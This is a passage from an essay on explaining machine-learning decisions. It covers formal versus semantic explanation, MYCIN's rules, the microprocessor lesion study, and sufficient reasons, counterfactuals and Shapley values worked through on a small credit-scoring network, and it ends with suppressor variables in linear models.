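The trace seems to belong in the third row, since it consists of the states and steps that lead from input to output. Yet Zednik says that citing individual parameter values rarely answers a "how" question, just as cognitive scientists rarely explain behaviour one neuron at a time. He imagines a loan model that has learned to combine its inputs into something like a category of foolhardy applicants. A developer who knew about that category could change the model's behaviour far more easily than one who knew only the weights. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), places arithmetic on the weights one level lower, at the level of implementation. If that is right, the trace answers a different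 question from the developer's; if it belongs at the algorithmic level instead, it answers the developer's question in far too much detail. Zednik never denies that the trace is an explanation. He thinks many kinds of explanation are legitimate but few are useful to any one person.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, adopts Leslie's distinction. Every model is "tractable", meaning it has the glass-box property. It is "intelligible" if an expert can inspect it piece by piece, and "fathomable" if a person can take it in all at once, which includes being able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. He holds that neural networks are only tractable, partly because they are not linear. But the credit network is not linear either, and a person can work through it in a minute, so size must account for much of the difficulty.

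Zerilli also recalls an earlier idea of Marr's, that some phenomena arise from many processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that, the trace is the best account of it available, because no shorter one exists. This would count against semantic explanation, but it would have to be shown for particular networks, and complexity alone doesn't show it. Zerilli's own response is to ask less of an explanation. People usually justify official decisions in terms of what someone believed and wanted, and he argues that an account of roughly that form is often enough to judge an automated decision, provided it tracks what the system does.

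### Valid but not good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess the trace, which they call the "straightforward explanation", in the most detail. They set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability (research into how a network's inner parts produce its outputs). It must concern the model, not the surrounding system; refer to things that really exist in the model; give an unbroken chain of causes; and make predictions that could turn out false. They find that the trace meets all four. It is also accurate, precise and free of contradictions, as one would expect of a complete record.

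They then ask whether it is any good, and compare it with a list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. A virtue, in their sense, is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. The trace does badly on five that matter here:

| Virtue | What it asks for | Their verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A short account | No compression of the original weights |
| Unification | One account that connects many observations | Treats every input independently |
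| Fruitfulness | Successful predictions about new cases | Provides no novel predictions |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes should spoil the account | A small change to one weight typically makes no difference to performance |
| Lawfulness | General principles about neural networks | States none |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, and say the trace fails on simplicity in particular.

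Some of these verdicts are less secure than others. The one on fruitfulness holds only for the trace of a single input. The record of one refusal predicts nothing about the next applicant, but the parameters that produced it predict the result for every applicant. Whether the trace is hard to vary depends on whether it is judged as an explanation or as a description. In the credit network, the last constant could move from −1 to −0.5 without changing any decision, so its exact value explains very little about who gets a loan. Yet −0.5 would be wrong as a description of the lender's model. The trace can't be changed at all and remain an accurate description, but it doesn't show which numbers matter to the decisions.

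Unification raises a more technical difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each virtue a formula, and the relevant one for data already in hand, which they call co-explanation, is

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)},$$

where $E$ is the explanation and the $x_i$ are the observations. It measures how much better $E$ predicts the observations together than one at a time. A trace gives each output with certainty, so all the probabilities are 1 and the result is $\log 1 = 0$. That looks like a failing mark. But take the earlier network that compared two files on each applicant. The one-line account, that the output is 1 exactly when the files disagree, also gives every output with certainty, and it also scores 0. The formula can't distinguish a pile of traces from the sentence that makes sense of them. The complaint that a trace treats every input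 separately is still fair, but what separates the two accounts is their length, so most of the weight falls on simplicity.

Simplicity matters to Ayonrinde and Jaburi because they think understanding involves compression. In the companion paper, they give the example of a pendulum. Its equation and starting position are enough to reproduce a long table of measurements, and someone who has the equation and starting position understands the pendulum better than someone with the table. They add that compression isn't sufficient for understanding, since a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand the original document.

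A trained network may be the best example of that exception. A model with 235 billion parameters is tiny compared with a list of every possible prompt and its answer, so the formal model already greatly compresses the system's behaviour. The trace fails to compress only relative to the weights themselves. People still lack a compression they can use, and what counts as usable depends on people as much as on the model.

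The objection about laws is harder for the other side to answer, because the deductive-nomological account itself requires a law. A network's parameters govern that one network, much as SCHUFA's table governs its scores, and this may be enough for a deduction. It isn't enough for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want principles that hold across networks. By their standard, we could know everything about one network and still understand almost nothing about others. They compare a researcher who catalogues every feature of one model to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved.

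### What the disagreement is about

Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation", and settling it would not change which documents a refused applicant receives. Erasmus and colleagues admit that a very complex explanation may be a bad one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the trace is a valid one. Both would agree that the trace derives the output and that hardly anyone could use it. Erasmus and colleagues call the derivation an explanation and treat whether people can use it as a matter of understanding. Fleisher (2022) instead treats understanding as the fundamental concept behind transparency, interpretability and explainability.

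Mathematicians have the same problem with proofs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, the trace of a network $f$ that turns $x$ into $y$ is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. Machine-checked proofs are now common, and they settle whether a theorem is true without necessarily helping anyone see why. The four colour theorem, for example, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Georges Gonthier's machine-checked proof of 2005 removed any remaining doubt, but it still relied on a computer to check the cases.

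Many mathematicians were unhappy with the 1976 proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that people wanted a proof they could understand, as well as the knowledge that the theorem held, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

Settling the vocabulary leaves open whether the formal model is missing something or contains everything that matters in a form people can't take in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their programme on the second possibility. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that, with the right explanation, people could understand everything important about such a system's behaviour, or in a weaker version most of it. They offer no argument for it and say that interpretability research would be intractable without it. The question is easier to examine with two older systems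 whose formal workings people knew completely.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program whose knowledge consists of rules collected from specialists, and it had several hundred of these in if-then form. A doctor could ask why the program requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print a trace of the relevant rules with every part labeled in readable English.

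William Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students and found that they weren't enough. His *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses the rule that patients under eight should not receive tetracycline, an antibiotic. The rule is easy to understand and apply, but MYCIN's rules didn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who doesn't know the reason can't judge when to break the rule, for example when saving a child's life matters more than preventing stained teeth. They also can't tell whether a patient a week short of eight is really different from one who has just turned eight.

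Clancey found another kind of gap in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule about meningitis checks that the patient is an adult before it checks for alcoholism. Both conditions must hold, so the order makes no logical difference, but it stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. The rule doesn't state the role of this ordering, and stating the role of a part is what Leslie means by a semantic explanation. Someone with the whole program could discover that role by swapping the two conditions and watching what the program asks, whereas no experiment on MYCIN would reveal what tetracycline does to teeth.

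William Swartout drew a similar lesson in *XPLAIN* (1983) from a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Translating its code into English showed users what the program did, but not why it was reasonable. The programmers had relied on medical knowledge to write the code but had left that knowledge out of it. Swartout therefore had another program write the adviser from medical facts and general principles, and record how it derived each step. The new adviser could then explain that it lowered the dose for a patient with high calcium because calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, so together they are riskier.

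These cases count against the idea that complexity is the only obstacle. On the deductive-nomological account, MYCIN's advice about a six-year-old is fully explained because it follows from a rule and the child's age. The rule fits on one line, so its length wasn't what kept the students from understanding it. Greif cites a distinction between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. The students lacked the second kind of insight, since they knew how MYCIN operated but didn't have the medical knowledge behind the rule.

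A defender of the formal account can reply that the trace fully answers "Why did MYCIN advise against tetracycline?" and that "Why is that good advice?" is a separate question about medicine. This is right, and it preserves the claim that the trace explains the output. But it makes the claim much less interesting, because the students were asking the second question, and the woman who wonders why her address should count is asking the same sort of question. With MYCIN, people could at least ask the specialists who had supplied the rules, but when a network learns a rule from data, perhaps no one has ever known the reason for it.

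### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

The roles of parts, by contrast, might all be discoverable from the formal model. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, observes that individual neurons in a network do simple arithmetic but, viewed in isolation, don't show how they contribute to the network's behaviour. The same is true of the transistors in a computer chip, but engineers already know how a chip works, so it is a good place to test methods for finding roles and check their answers.

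Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran such a test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, treated the games as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. Their data were complete and free of noise, and they could repeat any experiment exactly. People who study trained networks work under the same conditions, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to those of a physicist who could see and move every particle at will.

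One of the methods was the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that a particular transistor was responsible for Donkey Kong.

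No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up small circuits that do jobs such as adding two numbers, and any program can use them. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, this game, unlike the other two, needed a certain operation to work in a certain way. The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Each finding correctly identified something the game needed, but didn't establish the transistor's role.

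The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function was not to represent brightness. A statistical method for finding common patterns in the activity picked out signals related to the chip's clock and to its reading and writing of memory. These are real components, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them because they already knew the design. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy that an engineer would describe, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and those carry out instructions. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the divide-and-conquer approach in explainable AI similarly fails to show how a trained system works as a whole.

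The comparison with brains has obvious weaknesses, some of which Jonas and Kording discuss. Engineers designed the chip with only a few kinds of parts and little redundancy, so a single broken transistor often makes it fail, whereas a brain constantly loses cells and keeps working. A trained network falls between the two. It is as easy to record and rerun as the chip, but no designer assigned functions to its parts, and it can often lose a neuron without much effect.

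A better objection is that the experiment tested too coarse a behaviour, since a whole game uses most of the chip at once. A more careful experiment would compare short programs that differ in a single operation, say one that adds two numbers and one that only copies them, and look for transistors that matter to the first and not the second. That experiment would have a fair chance of finding the adder. If so, the study shows more about the limits of testing coarse behaviours than about the limits of complete data.

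This objection supports the formal side, because anyone could run the better experiment on the same simulation. The complete formal model of the chip determines what an adder in it does. MYCIN is different, because its rules left out the medical facts that would have justified them. But having the model isn't the same as knowing what role each part plays. Someone has to guess that there might be an adder before they can write a program that tests for one. They can then check that guess against the engineers' drawings of the chip, but no such drawings exist for a trained network.

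## Computing the reasons for one decision from the formal model

Nobody finds the adder in a chip without first guessing that there is one. Some questions about a single decision need no such guess, because the answer follows from the parameters and the input, whatever the parts are for. The lender's credit network is small enough to answer them by brute force. It has three yes-or-no inputs, so only eight different applicants are possible:

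| Steady income ($x_1$) | Debt ($x_2$) | Earlier default ($x_3$) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 | Refuse |

The lender approves people who have a steady income and no debt, and refuses everyone else. An earlier default never changes the decision. The refused applicant is in the last row. The debt alone caused the refusal, although the trace made the debt and the default look jointly responsible. Without the debt, the same person would have scored 1 and got the loan. The default lowered the score from −1 to −4, but −1 was already a refusal.

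We did this analysis without knowing what the two middle neurons do, but we had to list every case. A network with thirty yes-or-no inputs has over a billion cases, so researchers have defined exactly what they want to know about a decision and looked for ways to compute it without listing them all.

### Facts that guarantee the decision

Let $f(x)$ be the model's decision on an applicant with facts $x$, and let $S$ be some of those facts. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an applicant who shares the facts in $S$ with $x$ and takes all the others from someone else, $z$. The set $S$ is sufficient if

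$$\forall z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

A set of facts is sufficient if everyone who shares those facts gets the same decision, whatever else is true of them. A proof that a set is sufficient is called a logic-based explanation. Many researchers call it a "formal explanation" instead, which is unfortunate because Leslie's formal explanation is only the calculation and doesn't prove anything about other people's decisions.

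A whole application is always sufficient for its own result, so a sufficient set can include facts that aren't needed to guarantee that result. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that no longer guarantees the result if any one fact is removed. For the refused applicant, the debt is enough, since the lender refuses all four people in the table who have one. The income and the default aren't enough, even together, because somebody with both and no debt gets the loan. So $x_2 = 1$ is the only minimal sufficient reason for this refusal.

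Other decisions have several such reasons, possibly of different sizes, as *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) points out. Someone with no steady income, a debt and a default has two, because either the missing income or the debt would have been enough for a refusal. A minimal reason also may not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs. Fixing the first guarantees the result, and so does fixing the second and third together, though neither of those is enough alone. Both sets are minimal, but one is twice the size of the other. The distinction matters because finding the smallest reason can be far harder than finding a minimal one.

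### Changes that would reverse it

A counterfactual names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the same notation, changing the facts in $S$ can reverse the decision if

$$\exists z: \quad f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x).$$

Bassan, Huang and Katz call such a set a contrastive reason. If distance means the number of facts changed, the smallest contrastive reason gives the nearest counterfactual. For the refused applicant, it contains only the debt, because removing that one fact makes the score 1. People can use this information, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has mentioned it as one way of explaining an automated decision.

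The full list of either kind of reason is enough to work out the full list of the other. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in general in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, and show that every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every minimal contrastive reason. The applicant with a debt and no steady income has two obstacles, each sufficient for refusal, so they must remove both to get the loan. For an approved applicant, steady income and the absence of debt are jointly sufficient, so losing the income or taking on a debt would end the approval.

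A counterfactual describes what the model would decide if certain inputs were different, but in the applicant's life, changing one input may also change another. If they clear the debt by selling the van they work from, they may lose their steady income, and the lender would refuse them again at −1. The definitions also cover every combination of inputs, including impossible ones, such as a 22-year-old who has lived at one address for 25 years. If a model would treat such a person unusually, a reason may have to include an extra fact just to rule them out. Restricting the definitions to realistic people avoids this, but somebody has to decide who is realistic, because the model's parameters don't determine that.

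### Dropping one fact at a time

There is a simple way to find a minimal sufficient reason, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, set out for neural networks:

1. Start with all the facts in the application.
2. Take one out and ask whether anyone who shares the remaining facts could get a different decision.
3. If nobody could, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back. Then try the next fact.

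For the refused applicant, the procedure first removes the income. Nobody with a debt and a default gets the loan, so the income stays out. Removing the debt as well would leave only the default, and a person with a steady income, no debt and a default gets the loan, so the debt stays in. Finally, the procedure removes the default. Nobody with a debt gets the loan, so the default stays out and only the debt remains. This takes three questions, one for each fact.

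The order in which facts are dropped doesn't change the answer here, but it does for the applicant with no steady income, a debt and a default. Trying to drop the missing income first leaves the debt as the reason, while trying to drop the debt first leaves the missing income. Either fact can be dropped alone, but not both together, so dropping facts in batches is risky. A lender that controls the order therefore controls which true reason the applicant hears. Giving the applicant every minimal reason would remove that discretion, but the list may be very long.

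The question in step 2 is the hard part. It is answered by a solver, a program that either finds a person with a different decision or proves that none exists, without listing people one by one. To test the debt, we fix $x_2$ at 1 and let the other two inputs take any value between 0 and 1. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is never above 0, so $h_1 = 0$, and $h_2 = x_3$, which lies between 0 and 1. The score $2h_1 - 3h_2 - 1$ must therefore lie between −4 and −1, so none of the infinitely many possible inputs with $x_2 = 1$ leads to a loan.

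Solvers that work with ranges can overestimate them. For example, if a solver computes the range of $x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 by treating the two terms separately, it gets −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Such overestimates can keep a solver from confirming that a set of facts is sufficient when it is. The applicant then gets a reason with unnecessary facts in it, but never a false guarantee. Exact solvers avoid this mistake but are slower.

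### The score and the decision

Software in common use answers a different question. SHAP, probably the best-known tool for explaining individual predictions, gives each input a number for how much it contributed. It relies on a rule by Lloyd Shapley, an economist, for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the applicant's facts. Let $v(S)$ be the average score of everyone who shares the facts in $S$. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the share of fact $i$ among $n$ facts as

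$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula amounts to revealing the facts one at a time, noting how far each one moves the average score, and averaging these changes over every possible order. The average score of all eight applicants is −1.25 and the refused applicant's score is −4, which leaves a difference of −2.75 to divide among the facts. Revealing the default first lowers the average from −1.25 to −2, a drop of 0.75. The drop is also 0.75 after the income alone, and it is 1.5 after the debt alone or after both. These four cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, in that order, so the default's share is −1.125.

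The table gives all three shares. It also shows the same calculation for the decision itself, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.

| Fact | Share of the score | Share of the decision | In the minimal sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +0.25 | +0.125 | No |
| Debt | −1.875 | −0.375 | Yes |
| Earlier default | −1.125 | 0 | No |

The default is a major factor in one correct calculation and irrelevant in the other because the first explains the score and the second explains the decision. A default lowers the score of anyone with a debt but never moves anyone across the cut-off. When the Shapley calculation is applied to the decision, the default's share therefore drops to exactly zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists among the Shapley rule's properties that an input that never changes the output gets a share of zero,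 at least in the version that varies the inputs independently, as here.

The shares of the score are still useful because cut-offs change. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 0 to −2, it would refuse only people with both a debt and a default. The refused applicant would still be refused, and the only minimal sufficient reason would be the debt and the default together. A reader might have taken this explanation from the trace, but it is wrong for the actual cut-off of 0.

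The distinction between score and decision doesn't explain everything in the table. Income still has a share of +0.125 in the decision, even though it makes no difference for a person with a debt, because the calculation averages over people without debts, for whom income matters a lot.

Létoffé and colleagues give a starker example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley share is 0, while the second input's is 0.25. The first input's share is 0 because learning that it is 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if the second input is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already known to be 1, and these two changes cancel.

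They regard this as a flaw in how SHAP defines the game. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces it to sets of inputs that the calculation shouldn't count. Létoffé and colleagues now build the game from logic-based explanations instead, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes a score that is a weighted sum over minimal sufficient reasons. In the simplest such game, a set of facts is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't, which gives the refused applicant's debt the entire score.

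Whether this is a "flaw" depends on what the numbers are for. Shapley's rule works for dividing the gap between one score and the average, and it is the only rule with all four properties its supporters want. The numbers become a problem in a refusal letter, because a person who reads "default: −1.125" there will surely take it as a reason for the refusal.

Even when a score is a plain sum of points, a criterion's contribution depends on the comparison used. In SCHUFA's score, the Shapley share of the address criterion would be a person's points for it minus the average person's. If the average were 40, the woman who moved across town would have a share of −40, although she lost 94 points by moving. The share compares her with other people, but she presumably cares more about how her points changed from a month earlier.

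### Idle tests in a decision tree

Even a decision tree can require this computation, because the path to a decision, though easy to follow, can include facts that had no bearing on it. The lender's decisions fit a very small tree. It first tests for a steady income and refuses anyone without one. It then tests for debt and approves only applicants who have none. The refused applicant's path is "steady income, debt, refuse". But the debt was enough for a refusal with or without a steady income, so it would make no sense for a letter to list the income as a reason.

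Trees printed in textbooks have the same problem. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza and colleagues examine a published example that tells crosses from circles using two tests, and find an unnecessary condition in one of its three paths. They found such redundancy throughout the trees in research papers and surveys, in trees from several learning algorithms, and even in trees that other researchers had proved optimal. They also prove that a path can be longer than the real reason by any margin, even in the smallest possible tree for a mapping. They worry that a doctor who reads a path with unnecessary conditions may look at the wrong symptoms.

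Their algorithms fix this by removing the redundant conditions from a path, which takes negligible time. The remaining conditions can make a better reason than the exact values in the application. Suppose a path requires one input to be at most 10 and another at most 4, and a person has 0 for both. "Both were 0" is a sufficient reason, but so are the ranges, and the person learns much more from the ranges about how far they are from a different result.

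### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare such questions across three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. They propose that one kind of model is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for it. "Easy" in this table means that some method answers the question in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model:

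| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most $k$ facts reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ facts? | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many people who share these facts get approved? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

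For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but there is no polynomial-time way to find one unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples. Problems complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$ are harder still, and would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step. The last row is about counting, where the hard class is #P.

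The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model because the inputs don't interact. An algorithm ranks the facts by how far each one pushes the total towards the actual decision, then takes them from the top until the rest can no longer reverse it. The problem is harder for decision trees, even though they have perhaps the best reputation for being readable. Removing unneeded tests from a path is easy and gives a minimal reason, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient if any fact were dropped, but finding the smallest reason is NP-complete.

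Neural networks rank worst or joint worst in every row, which fits the common view of them. Barceló and colleagues also show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable, in their sense, than networks with 36, under a further assumption from complexity theory and with limits on the size of the weights.

These are worst-case results about whole classes of models, so we can infer little from them about any particular model. The credit network belongs to the hardest class in the table, yet eight rows were enough to answer every question about it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have captured what interpretability means to people, and they admit that the ranking depends on the question. For example, counting is easier for trees than for linear models, but finding the smallest reason is harder.

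Some of the difficulty also comes from explaining a single person's decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz study sets of inputs that settle the decision with a chosen probability, averaged over everyone in a fixed dataset. They prove that finding a minimal set takes only polynomial time, even for a neural network, while the same task for a single decision remains NP-hard. A lender might therefore find it easier to establish which inputs matter overall than to tell one applicant which mattered in their case.

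### The largest networks so far

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues ran the drop-one method on three image classifiers, for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs. The plain method averaged about three and a half minutes per digit and six and a half hours per traffic sign. They made it faster by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose outputs are ranges. Any set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When the ranges are too wide to show whether a set is sufficient, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. This cut the time for a traffic sign to under three hours.

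Quicker methods don't provide the guarantee. One of them, Anchors, tests random variations of an image and keeps the pixels that seem to keep the result unchanged. It took about half a second per digit, but the pixels it kept were actually sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits and 3 per cent of the colour photographs.

Judging by the listed layer sizes, the network for colour photographs has about 4.2 million weights. That is large for this kind of work, though the language model with 235 billion parameters is more than 50,000 times bigger. In 2026, Boumazouza and colleagues handled a more complicated design, a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. Their method, which uses ranges, took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics chip and showed that about 476 of the 1,024 pixels could vary. That leaves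 about 548 in the explanation, but they report a larger average, about 783, for their complete procedure.

The guarantees are also narrower than the lender's. In the credit network, the debt determines the decision whatever the other facts are. In these experiments, the guarantees covered only slight changes to the pixels outside the explanation. For the colour photographs, Bassan and colleagues allowed a change of 0.001, because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, that is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so the guarantee would cover no other stored photograph. Even so, after 1,000 seconds their explanations contained about 308 pixels on average.

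One way to get more out of these methods is to build a network that suits them. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses networks that process each input separately and add up the results. This structure lets the method rank the inputs much as in a linear model and find the smallest sufficient reason with far fewer solver queries.

The other is to accept a probability instead of a guarantee, for example that 95 per cent of people who share the facts get the same decision. These reasons can be much shorter, but adding a fact can weaken them. The lender refuses six of the eight possible applicants, so with a threshold of 75 per cent, a refusal can be "explained" with no facts at all. Adding the fact that the applicant has a steady income lowers the share refused to 50 per cent. The drop-one method therefore no longer works reliably, and Bassan, Huang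 and Katz note that finding even a minimal reason becomes NP-hard for decision trees.

### When the inputs are pixels or words

Faster solvers would not make a formal explanation understandable when its inputs mean nothing to the reader. "You have a debt" means something to the applicant because the input has a name and a place in their life. A list of 548 pixels is just as rigorous but explains very little to anyone. The problem is worse for counterfactuals. Létoffé and colleagues point out that every contrastive reason corresponds to an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model get it wrong. Advising an applicant to clear a debt is mathematically the same as attacking a model by changing a few pixels by amounts nobody can see.

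For text, an explanation that guarantees the decision depends on which words could replace the ones it leaves out. If any word can replace them, almost every variation is gibberish, and an explanation that holds even for gibberish will probably need to include nearly the whole sentence. If only sensible words can replace them, someone has to decide which words are sensible.

A person can sometimes work out what the solver's output means. In the story of the tank classifier, if the sufficient pixels had been in the sky in photograph after photograph, anyone looking at them would have suspected that the classifier was detecting the weather. But the viewer would have had to supply the concepts "sky" and "weather", because the solver outputs only coordinates.

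Even with well-named inputs, these reasons leave out how the model reached its decision. A lookup table with the same eight decisions would have the same sufficient reasons and counterfactuals as the network, even though it has no $h_1$ or $h_2$. The reasons also leave out why training produced the rule and whether the rule is good. Clancey's students already had a minimal sufficient reason for withholding tetracycline, the child's age, but it did not help them.

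Still, the lender's eleven parameters and cut-off are enough to prove that the second input determined this refusal and that the third never determines one. If a rationale includes the facts on which a decision depended, Leslie's strong claim about formal accounts is false. This doesn't refute his weaker claim, about how the components produced the result, because sufficient reasons and counterfactuals don't concern the components. Facts of the same kind exist for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but nobody can yet compute them.

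## Simple models whose parts can be read directly

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals leave out what a model's parts do. In a very small model this hardly seems to matter, because anyone who can read the formula can see what each part does. In Leslie's line, $y = a + bx + \varepsilon$, $x$ is the floor area of a flat in square feet and $y$ is its price in dollars. If $b$ is 1,000, the formal explanation includes the step "multiply the area by 1,000", which is nearly the same as the semantic explanation, "each extra square foot adds 1,000 dollars to the predicted price".

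### What a straight line lets a reader infer

Leslie calls this model completely interpretable from a technical point of view because it is linear, monotonic and not complex. Each of these properties lets a reader infer something different about a single case.

Linearity means the prediction changes at a constant rate. An owner who adds 100 square feet can expect the predicted price to rise by 100,000 dollars, without knowing $a$ or the flat's original size.

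Monotonicity fixes the direction of each input's effect across all cases, but not its size. In Leslie's example, a job depends on an exam, and a monotonic model can't select B and reject A if A scores higher and they are otherwise equal. The lender's credit network is monotonic although it isn't linear. An earlier default never raises anyone's score, but it lowers the score by 3 for a person with a debt and by nothing for a person without one. The network that compared two files on each applicant isn't monotonic. A missed payment in the bureau's file raises its output if the lender's file is clean and lowers it if the lender's file shows one too, so nobody can tell the effect of that entry without checking the lender's file.

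A model has low complexity when it has few inputs, the inputs interact little, and a reader can see what each part contributes. The reader can then conclude that nothing else in the model will overturn what they have worked out.

Leslie adds that the line is too simple for most real problems. A usable model of flat prices needs at least one or two more inputs, and problems begin when these are added.

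### Following a model and understanding its parts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions whether linear models deserve their reputation for being easy to interpret. He separates several things that people mean by it. A model is "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has "algorithmic transparency" if people understand how its training algorithm behaves. With a linear model, for example, they can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, which they can't do for a deep neural network. (Some later writers use this last term differently. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply it to the procedure that produces the output.)

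A person can simulate a model using only its formal explanation, even if the inputs are just called $x_1$ to $x_8$. Decomposability is close to what Leslie means by semantic explanation, and a model lacks it if its inputs have no plain meaning. A lender who knows the training algorithm can be sure that two engineers with the same data and inputs will get the same weights, but not that either of them knows what the weights mean.

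Lipton gives an example in which a weight's meaning depends on the model's other inputs. A linear model that predicts flu might give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether those inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often, vaccination may serve as a sign of frailty in a model with no frailty input, and the vaccine will look harmful. Once frailty is an input, the vaccine can look protective. Both models are linear and small enough to check on a pocket calculator.

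### A weight that cancels noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an even simpler case, which goes back to work by Stefan Haufe and others in 2014. The target $y$ equals a signal $z$ that the model can't see directly. One input is the signal plus some interference, and the other is the interference alone:

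$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z.$$

Suppose $z$ and $d$ are each −1 or 1, with equal chances and independently of each other. There are four equally likely cases:

| Signal $z$ | Interference $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best model is $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is always right. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that anyone who reads its weights of 1 and −1 as importance will think the two inputs contribute equally. Yet $x_2$ carries no information about the target. In the two rows where $x_2$ is 1, the target is −1 once and 1 once, so a person who saw only $x_2$ could only guess. A person who saw only $x_1$ would have to guess when $x_1$ was 0, and would be right three-quarters of the time overall.

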